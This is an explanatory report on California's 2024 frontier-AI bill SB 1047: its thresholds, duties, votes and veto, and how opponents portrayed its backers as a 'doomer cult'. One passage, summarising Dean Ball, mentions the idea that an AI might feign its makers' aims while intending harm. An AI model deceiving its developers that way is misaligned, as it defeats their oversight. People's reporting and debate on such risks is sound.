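# The "doomer cult" portrayal of SB 1047's backers in California, 2024

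## The bill, the two sides and the events of 2024

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI systems, which the industry calls "frontier" models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Lawmakers proposed dozens of AI bills that year, but according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, none drew more hostility from large technology companies, start-up founders and investors. Most of the opponents' arguments concerned the bill's text, but some opponents portrayed its backers as a fringe gripped by belief in an AI doomsday.

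### What the bill would have done

The bill placed duties on developers of "covered models", which cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power, as Goldman (2024) explained in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. Companies that spent $10 million modifying such a model were also covered, according to Andrews in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The official digest of the final text, on CalMatters' *SB 1047* page, lists the main duties. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which the bill defined as catastrophic outcomes such as attacks with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026 an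 outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer would report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and provided for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, if the legislature funded it.

### The two sides and their vocabulary

In California's legislature, the "author" of a bill is the legislator who carries it, and a "sponsor" is an outside organisation that formally proposes or promotes it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. (A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, lists the last as Economic Security Action California.) The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at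 "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. The blogger adds that a former girlfriend of his had explained AI risk to a state senator in person, and that the senator took it seriously.

Two investors in AI start-ups ran the most visible campaign against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will become very large. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* put the firm's assets under management at $42 billion. Y Combinator, run by Garry Tan, is an accelerator, which gives very early start-ups a little money and a lot of advice in exchange for shares. Both firms presented themselves as defenders of small companies against the AI giants, but each also owned part of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT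 and one of the developers the bill most obviously covered, so they had interests on both sides of the $100 million threshold.

Google and Meta lobbied against the bill or for changes to it, and three prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, supported it. The opponents' ordinary objections, as Goldman collected them, were about policy and did not depend on what the bill's backers believed about the end of the world. Opponents called the language too vague to comply with. They thought the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves, since a developer cannot control what customers do with a model after release. They expected the bill to burden start-ups and open-source models (models whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify), and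 they warned that China would gain from it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and a "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause such a catastrophe. The word is mostly hostile, though people who are called doomers sometimes adopt it. Astral Codex Ten said after the veto that the fight had shown "AI doomers" to be willing to stand up to Big Tech, and its writer included himself among them. An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes most limits on it, believing that the benefits will far outweigh the harm. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Part of the movement funds work on AI risk, which is why its name came up in the dispute over SB 1047.

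Plenty of the people involved in the dispute over SB 1047 were neither doomers nor accelerationists, although Wiener told Goldman that it reminded him of the Jets and the Sharks, the street gangs of *West Side Story*, and that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Some who had reservations about the bill or its timing still seemed to accept limits on AI. Ng thought some proposals for regulating AI were sensible and wanted a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography, but he did not think SB 1047 was sensible. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source platform Hugging Face, agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable but objected that the drafting overlooked the public bodies, charities and research coalitions that also train models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in June that regulation of this kind was premature and that the industry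 should first agree on a safety policy of its own.

### From the outline to the veto

Wiener first published an outline, SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. SB 294 was an "intent bill", which states what the legislature means to do without yet imposing duties on anyone. By Wiener's account, his office spent that autumn hearing from people in the technology industry. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024.

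FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions of the bill between March and August, five in each house. A description of the bill that was accurate in June could therefore be out of date by September, which matters when judging what either side said about it.

Hardly any legislators voted against the bill through the spring. The following votes come from FastDemocracy, LegiScan's *Votes* for the committees up to July, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for the Assembly floor.

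| Date in 2024 | Body | Ayes | Noes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Senate, full vote | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
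| 28 August | Assembly, full vote | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, agreement to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Wiener amended the bill on 5 June, and the Assembly amended it again on 20 June, two days after a hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supplied the analysis for that hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the bill gained broader protection for whistleblowers on the committee's recommendation. The timing was connected to a letter that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had published earlier in the month. They asked for such protection, arguing that existing law covers reports of illegal acts while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had left OpenAI that year, told CalMatters that the whistleblower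 provisions were among his reasons for supporting SB 1047. That reason is fairly practical, though he is also a doomer in the sense given above, because he believes that advanced AI could contribute to human extinction.

In the same weeks, Y Combinator circulated a letter signed by more than 130 start-up founders. The signers warned that "vague language" in the bill could "kill California tech", and that software developers might go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their work. A16z published its own open letter, predicting that the bill would stifle open-source AI and chill investment and small businesses. The firm also set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

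Wiener replied to both investors in a public letter on 1 July, the day before the Assembly Judiciary Committee voted. According to Transformer, he called their statements "inaccurate" and "highly inflammatory", and the claim about jail "categorically false". He argued that the large AI companies had already promised the White House that they would take safety measures, and that the bill would make this promise law. Later in July Wiener spoke at Y Combinator, thanked his critics for comments that had led to amendments, and said he was open to giving up one of the bill's more disputed features, a new state office called the Frontier Models Division.

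A16z restated its opposition in a letter of 2 August. The bill was then about to go to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which placed it on its "suspense file", where costly bills wait for a single day of decisions. Anthropic had offered its support in return for several amendments, including the removal of the Frontier Models Division. The committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August. These entered the text on 19 August, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August. The changes were substantial. The July version required developers to certify their compliance to the new division under penalty of perjury. The final text removed the division and requires developers to submit a statement of compliance to the Attorney General, while a Board of Frontier Models approves any later change to the definition of a covered model.

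The official record shows that the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9. Some published counts differ. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg on the evening of the Assembly vote, gave 41 to 9, as did the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), while Astral Codex Ten gave 49 to 15. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the Senate vote as 29 to 9. The likeliest explanation for the early counts is that members added or changed votes after the first tally. The Assembly allows changes, and its journal for 28 August notes one on an unrelated bill. The official figures are preferable, though the bill passed in every count.

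One senator voted against the bill in May and nine did in August, after Wiener had amended it partly to satisfy its critics. The campaign by a16z, Y Combinator and the large companies took place between the two votes and probably explains much of the shift, though the roll call cannot show which of their arguments persuaded anyone, or whether talk of doomsday played any part. The senators who agreed to the final text still outnumbered those who rejected it by more than three to one.

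At a symposium on generative AI in May, Governor Newsom warned against overregulating and chasing "a shiny object", but also said that California had "an obligation to lead". He took no public position on the bill while it was in the legislature. It reached his desk on 9 September, with a deadline at the end of the month, and he vetoed it on 29 September, objecting among other things that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. The legislature did not override him. He then convened a working group to draft a framework for regulating frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). SB 53 was Wiener's 2025 follow-up bill, which the Senate passed 37 to 0.

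### Four claims inside one portrayal

The harshest version of the attack on SB 1047's backers is that they are a cult, and that people worried about AI catastrophe hold a quasi-religious belief in the end of the world. That insult can't be checked, but the wider portrayal of the backers as a doomsday fringe includes four factual claims that can be. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a bill backed by a sect might still be popular, or sponsors who openly fear extinction might write a law about something more ordinary.

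- SB 1047 enacts a belief in human extinction, so that anyone who rejects the belief has no reason to want the law. The evidence here is the bill's text, above all its definition of critical harm.
- The backers hid their aims, and presented as light-touch safety rules a measure that would jail developers, force a "kill switch" on their models and end open-source AI.
- The backers are a small sect living on the money of a few donors. Their backgrounds, their funding and the range of their allies bear on this.
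- Nobody else wants such a law. Polls can test that directly, if their questions are fair, and Newsom's stated reasons for the veto show whether the governor who stopped the bill also rejected the concern behind it.

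## What opponents called the bill's backers, and who said it

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, applied the word "cult" to people worried about AI risk in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. a16z published it on 6 June 2023, three months before Wiener's first outline and eight months before the bill. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 mostly used other words, such as "doomer", "science fiction" and "EA". Some also argued that the backers' beliefs were a reason to distrust the bill.

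### Andreessen's essay of 2023

A week before Andreessen's essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* (2023), a report on the essay, notes that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the statement. The center's lobbying arm later sponsored SB 1047. Andreessen does not name the center where he writes about cults, but he was probably responding in part to its statement.

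He first argues that it is a category error to suppose that software could decide to kill humanity, because software is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no goals of its own. He also complains that believers in the danger offer no testable hypothesis.

He then questions the believers' motives, which he says he would normally avoid doing. He justifies this by saying that their position is unscientific and that some of them have called for physical force, including air strikes on data centres. He says some people who build AI talk up the danger because it makes their own work sound important, while others, such as professional safety experts and risk researchers, are "paid to be doomers". He attributes the rest of what believers say to a cult.

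Andreessen means "cult" fairly literally. He places this group in a Californian tradition that includes the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, though he allows that many cults are harmless. He writes that "'AI risk' has developed into a cult" and that it has drawn in real industry experts and wealthy donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He then quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society that will change everything, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. The transformation becomes the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that believers hope will change the world become bans and air strikes. He concludes that the group has "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult".

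The comparison depends largely on the text in brackets. Millenarian believers expect a reward in a purified world, and the nearest equivalent Andreessen can find is that people worried about AI hope others will acknowledge they were right, as anyone who makes a prediction does. The air strikes come from the most extreme proposals he had seen, and he offers no evidence about how many people in the supposed cult wanted them.

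The passage ends with its most direct statement about legislation: "their extreme beliefs should not determine the future of laws and society". Ten days later, Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado discussed the essay on a16z's podcast (*AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, 2023). Casado, a partner at the firm, later became one of the leading opponents of SB 1047.

Silicon Republic observed that Andreessen's optimism was unsurprising, since his firm had been investing heavily in AI start-ups. He makes the same kind of point about salaried safety researchers. Some people on both sides had incomes that depended on how the public saw AI, but this doesn't show that they were wrong.

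### What the two firms published in 2024

By the summer of 2024, opponents were campaigning against the bill through letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website, according to Wiener's public letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). In it, Wiener objected to claims that the bill would jail developers, ban open-source releases, expose start-ups to new liability and drive companies out of California. He did not complain that either firm had called him or the sponsors doomers or cultists. This is only weak evidence that neither firm had done so, since a politician might let an insult pass, but he was listing statements he considered inflammatory and would have had good reason to include such an insult.

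On 19 June, a16z published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with Anjney Midha, another of its partners. Midha (2024) said legislators had become preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns in the name of AI safety". He thought it highly unlikely that models would produce weapons of mass destruction on their own or become Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He called safety concerns "largely science fiction and theoretical" and a distraction.

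Midha granted that AI may let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but he thought their basic methods, such as deepfakes and targeted phishing emails, would stay the same. He therefore wanted the government to pursue malicious users and invest in AI for defence. Most of the interview concerns the bill's thresholds, liability rules and effect on start-ups, and the words "cult" and "doomer" do not appear in it.

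It is fair to count the interview in which Midha made the Skynet remark as part of a16z's campaign. It appeared on the firm's website, the interviewer was identified only as "a16z", and Midha finished by telling readers to read the bill, call their Assembly member and speak up on Twitter, where he said many legislators do listen. Formally, the remark is his own, because a16z states in a notice at the foot of the page that the views in its posts, podcasts and social media belong to the individuals quoted and not to the firm.

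The firm used the website stopsb1047.com to appeal to voters. Transformer quoted the site's claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", which is unrelated to the sponsors' beliefs about extinction.

In the passages that journalists quoted, Y Combinator's letter also criticized the bill rather than its backers. The founders addressed it to Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). They wrote that the bill could "inadvertently" threaten California's technology economy, a word that implies its backers meant well. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported that they wanted responsibility for misuse to rest "with those who abuse these tools", and that they asked for a "more balanced approach"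 that would still protect society from harm. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported their warning that the shutdown requirement could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener disputed several of the letter's claims about the bill. Simon Bain, the founder of a San Jose company that had not signed, was blunter, and told regulators through ITPro to stop wasting their time on "scaremongering and kill switches".

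The letter that a16z (2024) sent to Wiener on 2 August was the politest document of the campaign. The firm wrote that it was confident he meant to protect Californians and called this "a laudable goal". It then listed seven objections, none of which concerned anyone's beliefs about doomsday. They included the shifting threshold, the perjury penalty, the vagueness of the text and the disadvantage to open-source models. The firm also wrote that the bill interfered unlawfully with interstate commerce and that existing law already prohibited many of the harms.

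The firm also rejected what it called Wiener's "characterization of us as fearmongers". He had not used that word in his July letter, but he had called the claim about jail "a scare tactic". By then, each side was accusing the other of frightening people.

There is no known case of a16z or Y Combinator, as an organisation, calling the bill's backers a cult in 2024. People who link the cult label to a16z can point to Andreessen's essay, which the firm published, but he wrote it in 2023 about people worried about AI risk in general. The firm's letter to a state senator was a different kind of document.

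### Posts by individuals

Online vitriol grew sharply after the Senate passed the bill on 21 May, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*. Five days after the vote, Daniel Jeffries, who runs the AI start-up Kentaurus AI, published one of the most hostile posts, about Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety. Jeffries had spent several hours listening to Hendrycks and found him "charming, measured, intelligent and incredibly dangerous".

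Jeffries said that Hendrycks's p(doom), meaning his estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, was 80 per cent. He reasoned that someone who believed this but described the bill so mildly must be concealing its purpose. He claimed its real aims were to confine advanced AI to a few companies under government supervision, to destroy open-source AI and to hold developers liable for the rest of their lives.

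Jeffries's own post contains some evidence against this picture. He reports that Hendrycks thought "AI foom", a sudden runaway jump in an AI's abilities, was unlikely, and that Hendrycks had attributed belief in rogue AI to "cultural history", which Jeffries took as a dig at people who had read too much science fiction. A fanatic would be unlikely to hold these views, but Jeffries treated the moderation as a disguise and compared Hendrycks to Yoda in *The Empire Strikes Back*, who at first pretends to be a harmless old man.

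When Jeffries spoke to Goldman for her July article, he made much the same objections as most other critics. He did not want a small unelected board applying vague standards, and he thought legislation should deal with particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scams that clone a relative's voice. These objections did not depend on any view about Hendrycks's honesty.

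Someone posted a list of organisations that supported the bill and had ties to effective altruism (EA), including some that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had funded. Goldman reported that Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things". Tan was speaking for himself, and his reply makes no claim about the bill. It has force only for readers who know what EA is and already think poorly of it.

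In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, Brice (2024) described Casado as "a particularly forceful voice" among the investors who opposed the bill. Casado discussed the vote on a podcast the day the Assembly passed the bill. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, the co-host, Sriram, introduced him as one of the people who had led the opposition and admitted that he was no fan of the bill himself. Casado is not known to have called the bill's backers a cult in any post or remark. This is weaker evidence than the same absence in the firm's letters, because nobody has a complete record of what he said on podcasts and social media over several months.

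The only report of the word "cult" being used directly about SB 1047 in 2024 concerns Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and it is unreliable. According to *Yann LeCun Labels California SB1047 Author as "Doomsday Cult Master"* (2024), an unsigned item on the site Creati.ai, LeCun used the phrase in a post early on 1 July. The item identifies the bill's author and "cult master" as Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whom it also describes as a researcher on technology and the media, but the bill's author was Wiener. One guess is that LeCun had shared something Weiss-Blatt wrote about the backers and the site mistook her for the person under attack. Given so basic an error, the item cannot establish LeCun's exact words. If LeCun did write something of the kind, it would be the clearest use of the cult label in the campaign.

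LeCun's other remarks are better attested. In June he asked whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry" and predicted that AI start-ups would "just die" without open-source models. He added, "Seems pretty apocalyptic to me" (Lovely, 2024, *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*). Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who backed the bill, joked in similar terms about its critics, predicting that the harm they "doomsay about" would not materialise. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* reports that LeCun publicly rebuked the bill's supporters in September, a day after Hinton endorsed it. He used milder language than "cult", attributing what he saw as their distorted view of AI to inexperience and naivety.

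### Writers and trade groups on the same side

Brian Chau attacked the bill repeatedly in his newsletter, From the New World. After the Senate vote he called the Center for AI Safety "an extremist organization" and a "doomersayer non-profit", and noted that Bankman-Fried had funded it. His language was just as harsh in August, although the bill had changed. In the newsletter's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, he conceded that the latest amendments were a genuine improvement, especially on criminal liability. He then quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress whose district covers much of Silicon Valley. She objected that the bill had little evidence behind it, would hurt open-source development, used arbitrary thresholds and covered matters that belonged to the federal government.

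Chau offered to make explicit what Lofgren had implied "far more carefully". He said the bill served the baseless concerns of "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who paid the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. Lofgren's statement, as he quotes it, doesn't mention billionaires or salaries. Chau turned an ordinary policy objection into an attack on the bill's backers and presented it as a clarification.

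In another post in From the New World, he wrote that effective altruists "are like foreigners in their own country". He was comparing the movement to immigrants who change their new country and are changed by it. He thought the fight over SB 1047 had moved effective altruists from what he called "sci-fi logic" to talking about terrorism and national security.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gave the most developed account of the backers as a closed group in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which the online publication Pirate Wires ran shortly before the Assembly vote. He wrote that effective altruists working on AI "occupy a parallel universe" and had built "a kind of doomer echo chamber". Unlike Tan or Chau, he explained the ideas he had in mind. One is that an AI might pretend to share its makers' aims while intending them harm. Another is the "intelligence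 explosion", in which AI improves itself in a runaway loop. Ball thought these ideas supported a whole intellectual world whose members rarely had to defend them to outsiders. He also borrowed the phrase "structurally power-seeking" from an OpenAI employee who had used it to describe the same community.

Ball does not use the word "cult", though a critic who thought of the backers as one might well describe them as he does. He complains that they are insular and influential, which people also say of economists and defence planners.

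After the Assembly vote, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that calls itself centre-left, published *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. In it, policy director Todd O'Boyle accused the legislature of "passing laws based on science fiction fantasies" and said that the bill had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. He criticised the lawmakers' judgement and did not mention the sponsors. In a comment that Chau quoted, the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley similarly said that it "almost seems like science fiction" to see such a bill, then suggested a narrower one aimed at near-term harms.

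### What the different words did

The main expressions from 2024 fall into rough groups according to what each speaker was attacking.

| Date in 2024 | Speaker | Words | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Daniel Jeffries | "incredibly dangerous" | Hendrycks's honesty |
| 19 June | Anjney Midha | "largely science fiction" | The risk |
| 1 July, unconfirmed | Yann LeCun | "doomsday cult master" | The bill's author |
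| By 15 July | Garry Tan | "EA just doing EA things" | The group |
| August | Brian Chau | "unscientific Doomer billionaires" | The donors and the risk |
| Before 28 August | Dean Ball | "doomer echo chamber" | The group |
| After the vote of 28 August | Todd O'Boyle | "science fiction fantasies" | The risk |

Calling a fear science fiction is a rude way of saying it is unlikely to come true. That may be right or wrong, but the people who hold the fear could still be sincere and sensible. Skynet and the Terminator are machines that turn on people, whereas many of the dangers Wiener and his allies talked about involved people using AI to attack other people. Midha addressed both kinds of danger, while O'Boyle's comparison covers only the first.

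An attack on motives can succeed whether or not the risk is real. If Hendrycks had hidden the bill's purpose, that would be a reason to distrust his summaries of it, but the dangers of AI would be the same. Jeffries and Chau also made the accusation in a form that is hard to disprove. Jeffries took moderate language as a sign of concealment, and Chau described the talk of bioterrorism as a pivot away from the backers' real purpose of slowing AI research. If backers are doomers when they speak of extinction and disguised doomers when they speak of bioterrorism, nothing they say can count in their favour. Andreessen had asked believers in AI risk what would falsify their hypothesis, and Jeffries and Chau needed to answer the same question about their accusation.

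Tan's remark and Ball's reference to an echo chamber both mark the backers as outsiders, though Ball argues that they are and Tan assumes it. Such remarks encourage readers to think about who supports a law before they consider its contents. "Doomer" can have the same effect, but it also describes an actual opinion.

"Cult" combines these charges. It implies that the belief is irrational, that leaders and donors profit from it, and that members have cut themselves off from everyone else. This may be why the word is memorable. It also makes the charge hard to answer, because a reply to one part leaves the others unanswered.

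### Why opponents thought the beliefs were relevant

Several of these speakers had a reason, apart from the insults, to raise the backers' beliefs. People who expect extinction should be willing to accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it, so their beliefs help predict what laws they will ask for and how far they will go. Andreessen's worry about air strikes is an extreme version of this concern. Jeffries made a democratic objection, writing that people may believe whatever they like but "don't get to make laws for the rest of us".

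Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* makes the most careful version of the argument, without accusing the bill's backers of lying or calling them a cult. It starts from Hendrycks's estimate of an 80 per cent chance that powerful AI will pose an existential risk, a slightly weaker claim than the 80 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, which Jeffries attributed to him. The article reasons that if large models are that dangerous, they should be strictly regulated and nobody should be free to download and modify them. Otherwise the bill "seems like overkill", because downloadable models are valuable to start-ups and researchers. On this account, the sponsor's beliefs explain why the bill might discourage companies from releasing such models, and why the sponsor might not much mind.

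The "doomer cult" portrayal is weak because it treats the danger as all or nothing. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one per cent, or who worries only about a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, might still want the developers of the largest models to test them first. How much precaution is reasonable depends on how burdensome it is and how bad the lesser disasters would be.

Ball focused on process, contrasting Sacramento with Washington, where the Senate held "Insight Forums" from the autumn of 2023. More than 150 people attended from industry, universities, trade unions and civil rights groups, including both doomers and their critics. Ball credited these meetings with calming the senators. He thought California's legislators had listened mainly to one side, partly because at first nobody else had turned up. Wiener gave a very different account in his July letter, describing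 hundreds of conversations with supporters and critics and saying that Y Combinator was among the first he approached.

Ball also pointed out that people who help to draft a law are often well placed for jobs enforcing it. This is probably the best reason to care what the drafters believed. When a statute lets officials write guidance or move a threshold later, nobody can know the eventual rules from the text alone, so the outlook of the likely officials is relevant evidence. The argument is weaker when a bill gives officials less discretion. The August amendments replaced the Frontier Model Division with a board, though Chau maintained that the division had gone "in name only".

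Chau wrote that the Center for AI Safety expected AI research to lead to human extinction and that "consequently" the bill was designed to harm AI research. That conclusion does not follow from the belief alone, because a person who fears extinction might support a ban on research, a safety test, a whistleblower law or all of these.

Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* said that one could back the bill without being a "Yudkowskyan doomer", meaning someone who shares the prominent AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear of AI rapidly improving itself beyond human control. Wiener and the leaders of two of the three sponsors, Teri Olle of Economic Security California and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, each told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. They had an obvious interest in saying so while the Assembly was considering the bill. Their statements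 also leave out Hendrycks, whose organisation was the sponsor that critics had most in mind. The list of harms that the bill required developers to prevent is a better check on both sides' claims.

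## Whether the bill's text rested on a belief in human extinction

Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose objections Chau quoted, wrote that SB 1047 "seems heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks", as Lovely reported. Her complaint is about the bill rather than its backers' characters, so anyone can check it against the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in that text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Their absence proves little by itself, because drafters who feared extinction might have chosen milder words. A more useful test is whether someone who dismisses extinction, but worries about misuse and large accidents, would have a reason to want each provision.

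### Which models the bill covered

The bill's main threshold was measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. The total number of operations in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. A new model was a covered model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud rental prices when training began. The developer could use its own cost estimate if it was reasonable.

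Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a computing cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on the duties that went with it. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would reset both operation counts by regulation every year. The agency could not change the two dollar amounts, which would change only with inflation.

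The examples below assume a price of $1 million for every 10^24 operations, because at that price 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million.

| Example | Operations | Cost of computing | Status under the enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up's new model | 5 × 10^24 | $5 million | Exempt |
| A large company's new model | 1.5 × 10^26 | $150 million | Covered model |
| A costly fine-tune of a covered model | 4 × 10^25 | $40 million | New covered model |
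| A smaller fine-tune of a covered model | 1.2 × 10^25 | $12 million | Derivative of the original model |

The start-up falls short of both thresholds by a factor of 20. The large company meets both, but only because it spent the whole $150 million on computing. If it had spent only $90 million of that on computing, its model would have been exempt.

In June Midha listed several costs that might count towards the $100 million, including data sets, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs and the human feedback that developers use to refine a model. He called these "open questions without clear answers". Most were already settled, because the bill's text at the time counted only the cost of the computing power used in training. His question about earlier runs is harder to answer, because the bill does not specify whether a failed first attempt at the same model counts.

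Under the bill, a company that spends $40 million fine-tuning a covered model becomes a developer itself. If it spends $12 million, the original developer remains responsible, because the result is only a "covered model derivative", the bill's term for certain copies and modified versions of a covered model.

The enrolled bill appears to contain a drafting mistake about cheaper fine-tunes. Its definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a covered model nor a derivative. The June version of the clause had no dollar figure and included every smaller fine-tune, so the legislature probably created the gap when it added the $10 million threshold.

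Cheap fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a leak, which it thought roughly right, that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. OpenAI had told customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of that total. The committee supported the bill but had a practical objection. It doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through every modification up to nearly a third of its original training, as the bill then seemed to ask.

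### Whether falling costs would bring in small firms

Midha predicted that as algorithms improved and computing became cheaper, the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models" and hurt start-ups. In its August letter, a16z called it "a virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover a large number of them.

Cheaper computing does have this effect on a law that counts only operations, as SB 1047 did in March. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its 2 April hearing describes a bill with no dollar amount that covered any model above 10^26 operations, plus any other model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. A start-up that matched a 10^26 model with a hundredth of the computing would have come under the law.

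By June the bill had lost its performance test and gained a $100 million floor, which a firm could cross only by spending more, however cheap computing became. Falling prices would now take some models out of the bill's scope. If the price of computing halved, the model in the table that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations would cost $75 million and no longer be covered. A developer would then need more than 2 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. For the start-up with $5 million, computing would have to become 20 times cheaper before its money bought 10^26 operations, and it would still be $95 million short of the floor.

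Wiener made the same reply in July, stressing that a model had to meet both tests. He added that the White House's executive order on AI also used the 10^26 figure, and that this threshold excluded many models that, on the evidence so far, could not cause critical harm. Midha had already dismissed the dollar floor, arguing that it had "the same fundamental flaws" as the operation count because the state would still be regulating models instead of their misuse. That objection applies to any law that regulates models, and it doesn't show that this one would reach small firms.

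a16z had a better point about fine-tuning. The July version set no minimum cost for it, so Wiener was wrong to say that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million. At the price in the table, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, which few small firms would spend. At a tenth of that price they cost $3 million, and a modest company might well have crossed the line. The $10 million minimum in the enrolled text closed this route.

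The firm's other evidence was weaker:

- It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, GPT-4. That threshold was for fine-tuning a covered model, and these were totals for training a model from scratch, where the line was 10^26.
- It pointed out that many AI start-ups, including several of its own, had raised well over $100 million to train models. The floor applied to the computing for one model, so a company could raise $300 million, train two models for $90 million each and stay exempt. Start-ups that spend more than $100 million on a single model do exist, but they are not small businesses in the ordinary sense.
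- It compared the bill to export controls of the 1990s on supercomputers, which would now apply to smartphones. Those rules measured speed, whereas the bill counted the total work done in training. By a16z's own figure an iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations a second. At that rate it would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26.
- It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and the bill reserved that word for those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. A start-up that built a covered model into its own software had no new duties, though, as a16z noted, it could lose access if a court ordered the developer to shut the model down.

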